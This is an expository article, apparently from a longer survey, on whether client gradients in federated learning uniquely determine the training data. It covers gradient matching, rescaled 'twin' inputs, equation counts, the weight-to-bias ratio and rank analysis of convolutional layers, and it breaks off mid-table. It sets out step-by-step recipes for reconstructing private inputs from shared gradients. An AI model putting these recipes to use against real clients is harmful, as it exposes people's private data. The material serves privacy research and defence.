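# Whether gradients uniquely determine training data in federated learning

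## What a client sends, and what it would mean for it to determine the data

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with their owners. Each participating phone, hospital or company, known as a client, computes from its own data how the shared model should change, and sends only that change, called an update, to a central server. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, since typed messages and photographs make useful training data that people may not want to upload. They argued that an update generally contains much less information than the data behind it. A footnote in the paper gives an exception. If a model's input is a list of which words occur in a text, the nonzero entries of the update can reveal exactly which words the user entered.

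Researchers have reconstructed whole images and sentences from client updates, a practice called gradient inversion. Much of this work assumes that only one set of training data could have produced a given update. This assumption holds for only some networks and batch sizes.

### One round of training

A neural network is a function f, computed in layers, with many adjustable numbers called its parameters θ. A typical layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias to each sum, and applies a fixed nonlinear function called the activation function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The weights and biases of all the layers make up θ.

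A training example consists of an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, and a label y, the correct answer for that input. A loss function ℓ measures how far the output f(x; θ) of a network with parameters θ is from y. The gradient is the list of the loss's derivatives with respect to each parameter, and each derivative is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. Training moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

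The simplest protocol is FedSGD (federated stochastic gradient descent). In each round, the server picks some of the clients and sends them the current θ. Each client takes a batch of b examples (in the original version, all the data it holds), computes one gradient per example, and averages the b gradients entry by entry. It returns only this average, a single list as long as θ. The server combines the clients' lists, giving more weight to clients with more examples, and subtracts a small multiple of the result from θ. In FedAvg, a variant from the same paper, each client updates θ several times itself before reporting back.

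A server that wants to learn about one client's data therefore holds that client's averaged gradient, and it also knows θ, the architecture and the loss function. A passive server only reads what it receives, while an active one also alters the model it sends out. Only the batch S = {(x₁, y₁), …, (x_b, y_b)} is unknown. With the model fixed, the gradient is a function of the batch alone:

G(S) = (1/b) · [∇ℓ(f(x₁; θ), y₁) + … + ∇ℓ(f(x_b; θ), y_b)]

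Wang, Lee and Lei (2023) set up the problem this way in *Reconstructing Training Data from Model Gradient, Provably*. They add that the client chooses the batch, so the server cannot request a second gradient of the same examples at a different θ and must work from one value of G.

### Uniqueness, search and stability

A map is injective if it never sends two different inputs to the same output. Here the inputs are batches and the outputs are gradients. The gradient sums over the examples in a batch, so all b! orderings of the batch give the same gradient (40,320 of them for eight images). An attacker who recovers all eight images in the wrong order still has all eight. G therefore counts as injective if any two batches with the same gradient contain the same examples. Even if G is not injective, a particular gradient can still fit only one batch. Chen and Campbell (2022), who treat a single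 image with a known label, call the map "far from being injective in general" in *Analysing Training-Data Leakage from Gradients through Linear Systems and Gradient Matching*.

Whether a gradient determines its batch is a separate question from whether anyone can compute the batch from it. The product of two large primes determines both primes, up to order, but finding them can still be infeasible. Wang and colleagues note that an attack may fail either because several batches fit the gradient or because the algorithm cannot find the one batch that fits. They observe that most earlier studies assumed the first explanation. They also point out that the search problem is NP-complete even for one example, so no fast general method is known. That result concerns the worst case over all networks and weights, so some cases may be easy, and Wang and colleagues choose weights at which they can recover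 a batch efficiently.

Stability concerns how errors in the gradient affect the recovered data. Clients round their gradients to a fixed precision, and some compress them or add noise, so the server never holds G(S) exactly. Under these conditions, an injective map can still be useless to invert. Cubing is injective on the real numbers, but near zero an error of one millionth in the cube becomes an error of one hundredth in the root. Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) argue in *Inverting Gradients* that, even with more parameters than pixels, the difficulty of recovering an image depends on how nonlinear the gradient map is and on its conditioning, meaning how strongly inversion magnifies small errors.

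A blurred or wrong reconstruction can result from a failure of any of the three. Chen and Campbell rebuild an image layer by layer, from the output back to the input, and the sources of error they list are of more than one kind. Uniqueness fails when the equations at a layer have many solutions, of which the standard method picks the smallest. Stability suffers when the equations are badly conditioned or when errors from one layer carry over into the next.

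### Gradient matching and the assumption behind it

The assumption that a gradient fits only one batch entered the field with the attack that made gradient inversion widely known. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, start from random dummy inputs x′ and dummy labels y′, compute the gradient these would produce, and measure its squared distance from the gradient the client sent:

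D(x′, y′) = ‖∇ℓ(f(x′; θ), y′) − G(S)‖²

Zhu and colleagues then adjust the dummy data step by step to make D smaller. This procedure is called gradient matching, and nearly all later search-based attacks use it or a variant. They write that at the end of the optimisation the private data "will be fully revealed". They support this with experiments on small images and randomly initialised networks, in which the error in the image fell as the error in the gradient fell.

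The lowest possible matching error is D = 0, and the true batch always gives this value, so any method that reaches it has found a global minimum. But every other batch with the same gradient also gives D = 0. Zero matching error therefore proves that the attacker has the right data only if the true batch is the only one, up to order, that G maps to the observed gradient.

Zhu and Blaschko (2020), in *R-GAP*, asked under what conditions the minimum is unique and found cases in which it is not. Take a ReLU network without biases that sorts inputs into two classes, with labels y = 1 and y = −1. Let μ = y·f(x), which is positive when the network is right and grows with its confidence, and let the loss be log(1 + e^(−μ)). Now multiply the input by a positive number c. ReLU passes the factor through unchanged, so the input to every layer grows by c and μ becomes cμ. The gradient for each layer's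 weights is that layer's input, times the slope of the loss, −1/(1 + e^μ), times terms that c does not affect. The whole gradient therefore stays the same whenever

cμ / (1 + e^(cμ)) = μ / (1 + e^μ)

As μ increases from zero, the right-hand side rises to a peak near μ = 1.28 and then falls back towards zero, so it takes each value below the peak twice. For example, it is about 0.142 at both μ = 3 and μ ≈ 0.343. An image that the network classifies with μ = 3 therefore has the same gradient, in every entry, as the same image dimmed to 11.4 per cent of its brightness, however large the network is. Zhu and Blaschko call such pairs twin data. Gradient matching converged to the twin when they started it close by. The argument fails if the network has a bias, because a bias does not scale with the input.

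The twin in this example is at least recognisable, but other wrong matches may not be, and the attacker has nothing to check them against. Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *No More Guessing* that researchers usually score attacks by comparing the output with the true data, which a real attacker lacks. An attacker who rebuilds a photograph can judge by eye whether it looks like one, but can't do the same for a row of numbers from a table. Diana and colleagues conclude that existing attacks cannot certify their results without some prior knowledge of the data. One proof in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) nevertheless assumes a single answer. It collects all reconstructions whose gradients come within a small distance of the true gradient and states, without argument, that "only one of them is the optimal solution".

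### Counting equations and unknowns

A simple count can rule uniqueness out. If each input consists of d numbers and each label of one, a batch contains b(d + 1) unknowns. The gradient supplies M equations, one for each entry the client sends. Wang and colleagues give the resulting condition for identifying the batch:

b(d + 1) ≤ M

One network that McMahan and colleagues trained, for example, classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. Its inputs are images of 28 by 28 pixels, so d = 784. It has two hidden layers of 200 neurons each and ten outputs, one per digit.

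| Layer | Weights | Biases | Gradient entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 inputs to 200 neurons | 156,800 | 200 | 157,000 |
| 200 neurons to 200 neurons | 40,000 | 200 | 40,200 |
| 200 neurons to 10 outputs | 2,000 | 10 | 2,010 |
| Total | 198,800 | 410 | 199,210 |

With 785 unknowns per example, the condition allows batches of up to 253 digits. Knowing the labels raises this limit only to 254. A digit's label is one of ten classes, not an arbitrary real number, and *iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) showed that with the usual classification loss, the gradient for a single example directly reveals its label.

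The condition is necessary because G is continuous. A theorem that L. E. J. Brouwer published in 1912 implies that no continuous map from an open region of n-dimensional space into a space of fewer dimensions is injective. This rules out uniqueness even if reordered batches count as the same, because no two batches close enough to a given batch of distinct examples are reorderings of each other. The gradients of ReLU networks jump when a neuron switches on or off, but almost every batch has a small region around it in which no neuron switches, and the theorem applies there. A batch of 300 digits with known labels has 235,200 unknown pixel values, while the gradient supplies only 199,210 equations, so a typical batch belongs to a continuous family of batches with the same gradient, and that family has at least 35,990 dimensions.

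M is the number of entries the client sends, which can be far smaller than the number of parameters in the model. In low-rank adaptation, a method for fine-tuning large models, the client trains two thin matrices in place of each large one. For a 768 by 768 weight matrix and rank 4, that cuts the gradient from 589,824 entries to 6,144. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) presents an attack on vision transformers that clients train this way. It describes the inversion problem as underdetermined and searches only among images that a generative model can produce, which leaves far fewer unknowns per image.

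The limit from counting equations and unknowns does not apply if the data come from a finite set. Suppose two pixels p and q each take whole values from 0 to 255. The single number p + 256q determines both, although one such equation could not determine two real unknowns. Stored images also have whole-number pixel values, so a batch above the limit may still be the only valid one that fits its gradient. This kind of decoding is unstable, because if p + 256q is off by one, the decoded pixels are wrong. Finite precision sets a separate limit. The digit network's gradient, stored in 32-bit numbers, occupies about 6.4 million bits, and an image of 784 eight-bit pixels occupies 6,272. Beyond roughly 1,000 images, there are more possible batches than possible gradients, so some batches must share a gradient.

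Meeting the condition proves much less than failing it. Geiping and colleagues note that if a trained network fits several inputs so well that the gradient is zero for each, the gradient cannot distinguish them, whatever the size of M, though they add that exact zeros are rare in practice. The twin images above show that the same problem can occur with nonzero gradients. *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior* (2021) cites those images to support a general claim that gradients often hold too little information to recover the data, even when they are much longer than the data. Wang and colleagues reject that as a general rule and prove that, for a broad class of sufficiently wide networks with random weights, the gradient alone identifies the batch. The two positions are compatible if each is limited to particular networks, weights and losses.

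Which gradient entries an attacker holds can matter more than how many. *APRIL* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports an attack on a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches, using its gradient for one MNIST digit. Matching all 7,123,210 entries recovered the digit. When the attack left out the 6,528 entries for the position embedding, the parameters that encode where each patch sits, it produced meaningless patterns whose gradients were almost the same as the true one. When it left out a whole layer instead, it used only 6,533,002 entries and still recovered the digit. Because the patterns' gradients matched only approximately, the experiment does not show whether uniqueness or stability failed.

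Gradient entries can also be redundant. For a single digit, the first layer of the network in the table supplies 157,000 of the 199,210 equations, but each of its 200 rows of weight derivatives is the same image multiplied by a different number. Those 157,000 entries are therefore determined by at most 984 numbers, 784 for the image and 200 for the multipliers.

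## One input through a fully connected layer

A gradient most clearly determines the data when the batch holds one example and the network starts with a fully connected layer, where every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, usually plus a bias. An attacker can then compute the input by division, which shows that the input is unique and avoids a search over candidate data. Attacks that use algebra on the gradient's entries in this way are called analytic attacks.

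### The weight-to-bias ratio

Let the layer's input be x = (x₁, …, x_d). Neuron j computes

z_j = w_j1·x₁ + … + w_jd·x_d + b_j

and passes z_j to the activation function. The neuron's sensitivity, s_j = ∂ℓ/∂z_j, is the rate at which the loss changes as z_j increases. The weights and bias of neuron j affect the loss only through z_j. A tiny increase in w_jk raises z_j by x_k times that increase, and a tiny increase in b_j raises z_j by the same amount. The chain rule therefore gives

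∂ℓ/∂w_jk = s_j·x_k and ∂ℓ/∂b_j = s_j

The client sends both numbers. If s_j is not zero, dividing the first by the second gives x_k. The label, the loss function and all later layers affect these numbers only through s_j, which cancels, so the attacker does not need to know any of them.

Suppose the input is (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) with label 1, and the first layer has two ReLU neurons. Neuron 1 has weights (1, 2, −1) and bias 0.1, so z₁ = 0.4. Neuron 2 has weights (1, −1, 1) and bias −0.7, so z₂ = −0.1 and its output after ReLU is zero. The network's output is twice the first neuron's output plus the second's, so f = 0.8. The loss is ½(f − 1)², and its derivative with respect to f is f − 1 = −0.2. Its derivative with respect to z₁ is twice that, so s₁ = −0.4. Small changes in z₂ don't affect the output, so s₂ = 0.

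| Neuron | Weight derivatives | Bias derivative | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.08, −0.20, −0.36 | −0.4 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | undefined |

One active neuron is enough to recover the whole input. A layer with 200 active neurons gives 200 copies of it.

The observation goes back to *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption* (Phong, Aono and colleagues, 2017), which pointed out that gradients can leak local data to a server that follows the protocol. It proposed that clients encrypt their gradients in a way that lets the server add them without reading them. Newer analytic attacks, such as the one in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (2026), still depend on the same ratio. Chen and Campbell state the result for a layer whose bias is nonzero, but the division uses the derivative of the bias rather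 than its value, and that derivative exists even when the bias is zero, as long as the clients train it.

### Working back through the layers

Geiping and colleagues extend the result to deeper networks. Their Proposition 3.1 concerns a network with a fully connected layer that has a bias, preceded only by fully connected layers, which may lack biases. If the derivative of the loss with respect to each of these layers' outputs has at least one nonzero entry, the gradient uniquely determines the network's input. The loss function and the layers after the one with the bias can be of any kind.

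The proof is also a recipe for the attacker. It starts at the layer with the bias and moves towards the input:

1. The ratio gives the input h of the layer with the bias. The bias derivatives are that layer's sensitivities.
2. The derivative of the loss with respect to each entry h_k is the sum, over the layer's neurons j, of w_jk·s_j. The attacker knows all of these numbers.
3. The vector h is also the output of the layer before. Where h_k is positive, ReLU has slope 1, so the sensitivity of neuron k in the earlier layer equals the derivative from step 2. Where h_k is zero, the sensitivity is zero.
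4. Dividing the weight derivatives of an active neuron in the earlier layer by its sensitivity gives that layer's input, with no need for a bias. The attacker repeats steps 2 to 4 until the first layer.

In the three-number example, suppose the clients train no biases in the first layer, but the output neuron has a bias, currently zero. The output neuron's bias derivative is −0.2 and its weight derivatives are −0.08 and 0. Dividing the weight derivatives by the bias derivative gives first-layer outputs of 0.4 and 0. The derivatives of the loss with respect to these outputs are the output neuron's weights, 2 and 1, times −0.2, which gives −0.4 and −0.2. Neuron 1 is active, so its sensitivity is −0.4, and dividing its weight derivatives by −0.4 gives (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) as before.

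Neuron 2 shows why the proposition must specify whether "output" means the value before or after ReLU. The loss has a derivative of −0.2 with respect to this neuron's output after ReLU, but its weight derivatives are all zero because the neuron is off. The detailed proof by Geiping and colleagues assumes a nonzero derivative after ReLU and sets it equal to the derivative before ReLU, which is correct only for an active neuron. The proposition holds if "output" means the value before activation. Every layer on the way back must then have a neuron with nonzero sensitivity.

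The recipe does not depend on ReLU. Eltaras, Malluhi and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks*, point out that the slope of most common activation functions can be computed from the function's output. For an output o, the slope is o(1 − o) for sigmoid and 1 − o² for tanh. An attacker who has recovered a layer's output can therefore carry out step 3 for these functions too.

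If other kinds of layers come before the fully connected one, as in most image classifiers, the ratio gives the features those layers computed, not the image itself. Recovering the image from these features is a separate problem that depends mainly on the convolutional layers.

### Inputs that leave no trace in the first layer

The division fails if every sensitivity in the layer is zero. With ReLU, this happens when an input activates no neuron. In the example network, the inputs (0, 0, 0.5) and (0.1, 0, 0.4) both give negative values at both neurons, and the output is 0 in each case. If both inputs have the label 1, their gradients are identical. Any other input with that label that turns both neurons off gives the same gradient, so the gradient fits infinitely many inputs.

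Inputs that leave every neuron in a wide layer off are rare, at least before training. The digit classifier of McMahan and colleagues has 200 neurons in its first layer. If the server draws the initial weights and biases independently from distributions symmetric about zero, a given image leaves each neuron off with probability one half, and all 200 off with probability 2⁻²⁰⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. A later layer whose neurons are all off causes the same failure, because no derivative passes back through it. Narrow layers are therefore the more likely cause, and training can make the failure more or less likely.

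Sensitivities also vanish where the loss is flat, as with the hinge loss. For a two-class network with margin μ = y·f(x), the hinge loss equals 1 − μ when μ is below 1 and zero otherwise. All inputs with margins above 1 have a gradient of exactly zero, so no attack can tell them apart. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−μ)), has slope −1/(1 + e^μ), which approaches zero as μ grows but never reaches it. According to Geiping and colleagues, trained networks rarely produce exact zeros in practice because training uses random batches and randomly altered copies of the images, and stops after finitely many passes through the data.

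Small sensitivities make the recovery less stable, although they do not affect uniqueness because they cancel in the ratio. At a margin of 10, the slope of the logistic loss is about −0.000045. With a sensitivity of that size, an error of one millionth in a weight derivative shifts the recovered pixel by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, therefore ignore neurons whose bias derivative is at most 10⁻⁸ in absolute value and weight the others by the square of that derivative. For a single input, this gives a weighted average of the ratios in which the most sensitive neurons count most.

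### Networks without biases

If the clients train no biases, the gradient contains the products s_j·x_k but not s_j itself, so each neuron's weight derivatives equal the input multiplied by an unknown number. In the geometry that Bouros and Liavas use, the ratios of weight to bias derivatives for one input all fall on a single point, the input itself. Without the bias derivatives, the weight derivatives determine only a line through the origin on which the input lies. Because an image's pixels cannot be negative, that line determines the image except for its brightness.

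The rest of the gradient may still determine the brightness. In a two-class ReLU network with the logistic loss, however, it can leave two possibilities, the true input and the rescaled twin that Zhu and Blaschko found. Twins also exist with leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero, because it too passes a positive factor through unchanged. For the earlier example with a margin of 3, the two inputs compare as follows:

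| | True input | Twin |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of the input | 1 | 0.114 |
| Margin μ | 3 | 0.343 |
| Probability given to the correct class | 95.3% | 58.5% |
| Loss | 0.049 | 0.536 |
| Slope of the loss | −0.047 | −0.415 |
| Scale × slope | −0.047 | −0.047 |

The weight derivatives depend on the scale and the slope only through their product, which is why they are the same for both inputs even though the twin's loss is eleven times as large. Adding a bias of zero to the output neuron would not change the network's output, but the bias derivative would distinguish the two inputs. For an input with label 1, that derivative would equal the slope, about −0.047 for the true input and −0.415 for the twin.

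An attacker can calculate the possible margins from the weights and their derivatives. In every layer, the products of each weight and its derivative add up to −μ/(1 + e^μ), where μ is the margin. In the example this sum is −0.142, which only the margins 3 and 0.343 produce. Each candidate margin gives the slope of the loss, from which the attacker can work back through the layers to one input. A fully connected ReLU network without biases thus leaves at most two candidate inputs, as long as every layer has at least one nonzero sensitivity. Misclassified inputs have negative margins, for which the sum fits only one margin, so no other input gives the same gradient.

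If the true margin is above about 1.28, where μ/(1 + e^μ) peaks, the twin is dimmer than the true image. At a margin of 10, its brightness is about 0.009 per cent of the original, so it is almost black. If the true margin is below 1.28, the twin is brighter, and some of its pixels may exceed the largest allowed value, which would rule it out as the true image.

Zhu and Blaschko suggest that twins partly explain why gradient matching depends so much on its starting point. Random dummy data usually have a margin near zero, which is closer to the twin's margin than to that of a confidently classified image. Their only direct evidence is one search they started near the twin. The explanation cannot apply to the sigmoid networks in the original gradient-matching experiments, because scaling a sigmoid's input does not scale its output by the same factor.

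Rescaled pairs also occur in models that have no activation function. Linear regression without a constant term predicts w·x, and with the loss ½(w·x − y)² its gradient is (w·x − y)x. Multiplying x by c = y/(w·x) − 1 leaves this gradient unchanged. If the prediction is 0.4 and the correct value is 1, then c = 1.5. The prediction error shrinks from −0.6 to −0.4, so the gradient is −0.4 × 1.5x = −0.6x, the same as for the original input.

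Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, study such coincidences in machine unlearning, the removal of particular data from a trained model. They ask whether a dishonest model owner could pass off one data point as another with nearly the same gradient. For linear regression and one-layer neural networks, they prove that the inputs whose gradients lie within ε of a given gradient fill a volume that shrinks in proportion to ε, and in proportion to ε^d once ε is small enough. An input drawn at random will therefore almost never match. The match may still not be unique, because two isolated points have zero volume, and a search that gradually reduces the matching error can end at the wrong one.

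### Three or more classes

The twin depends on there being only two classes. Classifiers with more classes usually end in a softmax, which turns the output scores v₁, …, v_n into probabilities p_j proportional to e^(v_j). They are usually trained with cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. The sensitivity of output j is then p_j − 1 if j is the correct class and p_j otherwise.

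Suppose that multiplying the input by c leaves the gradient of such a network unchanged, again with ReLU and no biases. The input to the last layer is also multiplied by c, so all the output sensitivities must be divided by c. The ratio p_j/p_k between any two wrong classes must therefore stay the same. But the rescaling changes this ratio from e^(v_j − v_k) to e^(c(v_j − v_k)), and the two are equal only if c = 1 or v_j = v_k. For example, if two wrong classes have scores that differ by 1, scaling by 0.114 would reduce the ratio from 2.72 to 1.12. A twin can exist only if the network gives every wrong class exactly the same score, which is unlikely. With two classes there is only one wrong class, so the condition is always met.

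The same argument rules out other inputs as well as rescaled ones. The weight derivatives of the last layer are the products of its sensitivities and its inputs, so any two examples with the same derivatives must have last-layer inputs that are multiples of each other. The multiple is positive because ReLU outputs are never negative, and the correct class must be the same because only its sensitivity is negative. Comparing the wrong classes then shows that the multiple is 1. The attacker can therefore compute the last layer's input and sensitivities and continue backwards with steps 2 to 4 of the recipe. Proposition 3.1 requires a bias somewhere, but the input to a ReLU network with three or more classes can normally be recovered without one.

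### A uniqueness theorem for one example

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, prove that two single examples with exactly the same gradient must have the same input and the same label. The theorem assumes a fully connected network with biases in every layer, a softmax output, the cross-entropy loss, and one-hot labels, which have a 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. The inputs can be any real numbers, so the result does not rely on limits on pixel values. The paper studies data forging, in which a model's owner replaces a training batch with a different one that has nearly the same gradient, to hide which data the model learned from. For larger batches, Suliman and colleagues prove that different data can share a gradient.

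The proof applies the weight-to-bias ratio twice. In the first layer, equal bias derivatives mean that the two examples have equal sensitivities, and equal weight derivatives then mean that they have equal inputs. The same reasoning shows that they have the same last-layer input, and hence the same probabilities. The output sensitivities are the probabilities minus the label, so the labels must be equal too.

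This last step requires one-hot labels, or at least that every label's entries have the same sum. If the entries of a label y add up to v, the output sensitivities are v·p − y. With probabilities (0.5, 0.5), the labels (1, 0) and (1.5, 0.5) both give sensitivities of (−0.5, 0.5).

The first step is valid only if at least one first-layer sensitivity is nonzero, since otherwise equal products of input and sensitivities do not imply equal inputs. The theorem does not list this condition. Two different inputs with the same label that turn off every ReLU neuron in the first layer are a counterexample. The conclusion about the label still holds, because softmax never gives a class a probability of exactly 1, so the output sensitivities are never all zero. Multi-class logistic regression has only one layer, which is both the first layer and the output layer, so the theorem always holds there and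 a single example's gradient determines both its input and its label.

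## One image through convolutional layers

In a fully connected layer, each weight multiplies one input value, so its derivative involves only that input value. Convolutional layers, which process the pixels in most image classifiers, apply the same few weights all over the image. The ratio of the weight gradient to the bias gradient then no longer gives the input, and whether the gradient determines the image depends on the network's architecture.

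### Weight sharing

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixels beneath them, then sums the products and a bias to get one output. It uses the same weights at every position, which is called weight sharing. The distance the filter moves between positions is its stride. A layer usually has several filters, and each produces its own map of outputs, called a channel. A colour image has three channels, and a filter has separate weights for each.

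The images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, are 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. Six filters of 4 by 4 pixels with a stride of 2 turn such an image into 1,350 outputs using 288 weights. A fully connected layer with as many outputs would need more than four million weights.

Let s_p be the sensitivity of a filter's output at position p, and let x_(p+k) be the pixel under weight k at that position. Every position contributes to the derivative for every weight:

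∂ℓ/∂w_k = Σ_p s_p · x_(p+k) and ∂ℓ/∂b = Σ_p s_p

The input is again (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), and the filter has weights 1 and 2 and a bias of zero. It fits at two positions and gives outputs of 1.2 and 2.3. Both pass through ReLU to an output neuron that has weights 4 and −1, a bias, and a sensitivity of −0.1, so the filter's sensitivities at the two positions are −0.4 and 0.1. The derivatives are −0.03 and −0.11 for the filter's weights and −0.3 for its bias. Dividing each weight derivative by the bias derivative gives 0.1 and about 0.37, neither of which is an input value.

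### Solving for the input layer by layer

The attack by Zhu and Blaschko, called R-GAP, starts at the output and works back one layer at a time. When it reaches a convolutional layer, it already has the layer's outputs and sensitivities from the layers after it. These give two sets of linear equations for the layer's input:

- **Weight constraints.** Applying the filters to the input must produce the known outputs. Each output gives one equation, except that a ReLU output of zero gives none.
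- **Gradient constraints.** Combining the input with the sensitivities must produce the observed weight derivatives. Each weight gives one equation.

In the example, the ratio at the output neuron gives the outputs 1.2 and 2.3, and the neuron's weights times −0.1 give the sensitivities. The equations are:

x₁ + 2x₂ = 1.2
x₂ + 2x₃ = 2.3
−0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ = −0.03
−0.4x₂ + 0.1x₃ = −0.11

The equations have only one solution, (0.2, 0.5, 0.9). The last equation follows from the other three, so the system's rank, the number of equations left after removing redundant ones, is 3. A layer's equations determine its input if and only if the rank equals the number of unknowns.

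If the output neuron's weights are instead 1 and 2 and its sensitivity stays at −0.1, the filter's sensitivities become −0.1 and −0.2. The gradient constraints are then the weight constraints multiplied by −0.1, so the rank drops to 2. Every input of the form (0.2 + 4t, 0.5 − 2t, 0.9 + t) satisfies all four equations. With the same label, one such input, (0.4, 0.4, 0.95), has the same gradient as the true input, even though the system has more equations than unknowns.

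If the first layer's rank is too low, the gradients never determine the image uniquely. Any change to the image that still satisfies the first layer's equations leaves that layer's outputs unchanged. Later layers depend only on those outputs, so the loss, the later gradients and the first layer's sensitivities also stay the same. The gradient constraints keep the first layer's own gradients the same. With ReLU, the change must also be small enough not to switch on a neuron that was off. Adding parameters to later layers does not help, because those layers receive identical inputs from both images. In the CIFAR-10 example, the 1,350 outputs and 288 weights give at most 1,638 equations for 3,072 unknowns, so each image belongs to a family with at least 1,434 dimensions.

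Conversely, if the final layers determine their input and every convolutional layer has full rank, the gradient determines the image. Any other image with the same gradient would have to satisfy the same equations at each layer, back to the pixels. The condition on the final layers matters in two-class networks without biases, where the rescaled twin can have the same gradient even if all the ranks are full.

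### Virtual constraints and the rank analysis index

A deficient layer further inside the network may be harmless, because its input cannot take arbitrary values. Six filters of 3 by 3 pixels with a stride of 1 turn the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image into 5,400 outputs. Those outputs must lie in a set of at most 3,072 dimensions, which puts 2,328 extra conditions, which Zhu and Blaschko call virtual constraints, on the next layer's input. Most activation functions make these constraints nonlinear, so R-GAP cannot include them in its linear systems. Gradient matching uses them automatically, because it only considers layer inputs that some image produces.

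An experiment on two six-layer networks supports this explanation. The networks are identical except that the second convolutional layer of one was cut to 20 channels so that recovery requires virtual constraints. With this change, R-GAP's mean squared error on CIFAR-10 images rose from 0.010 to 1.4, while the error of gradient matching rose only from 0.050 to 0.053.

Zhu and Blaschko combine the three kinds of equations in a rank analysis index. For layer i it is

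|x_i| − |W_i| − |z_i| − |V_i|

where |x_i| is the number of unknown inputs, |W_i| the number of weights, |z_i| the number of outputs and |V_i| an estimate of the number of virtual constraints. To estimate |V_i|, they add up the surplus of outputs over inputs in the earlier layers and subtract any shortfall of equations there. A positive index means that the layer has too few equations, and the layer with the highest index sets the value for the whole network.

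They tested the index by running gradient matching against five networks on CIFAR-10 images.

| Index | Where equations are lacking | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| −484 | nowhere | 4.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 405 | a layer close to the image | 0.056 |
| 405 | a layer close to the image | 0.063 |
| −208 | an inner layer, but virtual constraints make up for it | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 316 | an inner layer, even with virtual constraints | 0.013 |

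The errors follow the order of the index, and at errors of about 10⁻⁴ or less, people can hardly tell the reconstruction from the original. Among the first three networks, a larger one still failed to reveal the image if a layer near the data had too few equations, contrary to the common assumption that models with more parameters leak more. Five networks are a small sample, but for the first layer, the argument about identical outputs proves the effect of too few equations without experiments.

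A positive index at the first layer rules out uniqueness, because the rank can never exceed the number of equations. A negative index does not prove that the solution is unique, since some of the equations may be redundant, as in the three-number example, and the number of virtual constraints is an approximation. Zhu and Blaschko describe the index as an upper bound on the risk.

### Removing a skip connection

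The index also suggests how to make a network leak less. In a residual network (ResNet), skip connections add the input of a block of layers to the block's output. Suppose a block first squeezes its input x₁ into a much smaller x₂ = W₁x₁ and then computes W₂x₂. The squeeze loses information about x₁, but a skip connection makes the block's output f = W₂x₂ + x₁, so an attacker who has f and x₂ can recover x₁ by subtracting W₂x₂. Zhu and Blaschko show, for layers without activation functions, that a skip over two layers can restore full rank, while a skip over a single layer does not change the number of equations.

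One experiment compared three versions of ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, trained on CIFAR-10. One was intact, one lacked the skip connection in the third block, and one lacked the connection in the eighth. Removing the third-block connection raises the index substantially, and it nearly tripled the reconstruction error. Removing the eighth-block connection leaves the index unchanged and had little effect on the error. Both altered networks classified images at least as well as the original. Skip connections also make the attacker's search easier, so the error may have increased partly because the search became harder, but the eighth-block result suggests that this is not the main cause.

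The index did not predict the result of the same test on ResNet-101. It was about −14,000 for the original network and for two versions with a skip connection removed, so the image should have been recoverable from all three. But the errors were 0.96, 1.8 and 1.3, far above the error of any network in the table. Either the surplus equations were redundant or, more likely in such a deep network, the search failed to find the image.

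### Counting rank instead of equations

Chen and Campbell trace the difficulty with convolutional layers to weight sharing. For a network with d convolutional layers they propose the metric

c(M) = Σ_i (d − i + 1)/d · (rank_i − n_i)

where n_i is the number of unknowns at layer i and rank_i is the rank of its weight and gradient constraints together. The metric is zero if every layer has full rank and negative otherwise. Deficits near the image count most. Unlike the rank analysis index, it adds up the deficits of all layers instead of taking the worst layer, and it leaves out virtual constraints.

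Using the rank corrects a small but systematic error in the count, which includes redundant equations. For any two filters, a and b, combining a's gradient constraints using b's weights gives the same equation as combining b's weight constraints using a's sensitivities. A layer with F filters therefore has F² redundant equations. The layer with six 4 by 4 filters has 1,638 equations, but Chen and Campbell report a deficit of 1,470, which implies a rank of 1,602, or 36 fewer. In all eight deficient layers in their experiments, the rank is lower than the count by F².

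The two pairs disagree about virtual constraints. Chen and Campbell argue that these become redundant if the attacker solves the equations of all layers jointly, and they found that adding them to their attack's objective hardly improved the results. They are right about the redundancy, since a joint solution only allows layer inputs that come from some image. But their metric scores each layer separately, and in that case the virtual constraints do add information.

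Their own experiments allow a comparison of the two measures. They attacked eight small networks with Geiping and colleagues' gradient matching method and with a hybrid that solves the linear systems, then corrects the solution by gradient matching. The table adds the rank analysis index, calculated from Zhu and Blaschko's formula. The errors are averages over two CIFAR-10 images.

| Filters in each convolutional layer | c(M) | Index | Error, gradient matching | Error, hybrid |
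|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | −2,490 | 0.229 | 0.0008 |
| 6 (stride 2) | −1,470 | 1,434 | 0.326 | 0.0051 |
| 6, 3 (stride 2) | −2,266 | 2,196 | 0.409 | 0.0478 |
| 6 (stride 2), 3 (stride 2) | −1,995 | 2,475 | 0.474 | 0.0322 |
| 6, 9 | 0 | −2,490 | 0.230 | 0.0020 |
| 1, 6 | −2,146 | 2,145 | 0.508 | 0.0417 |
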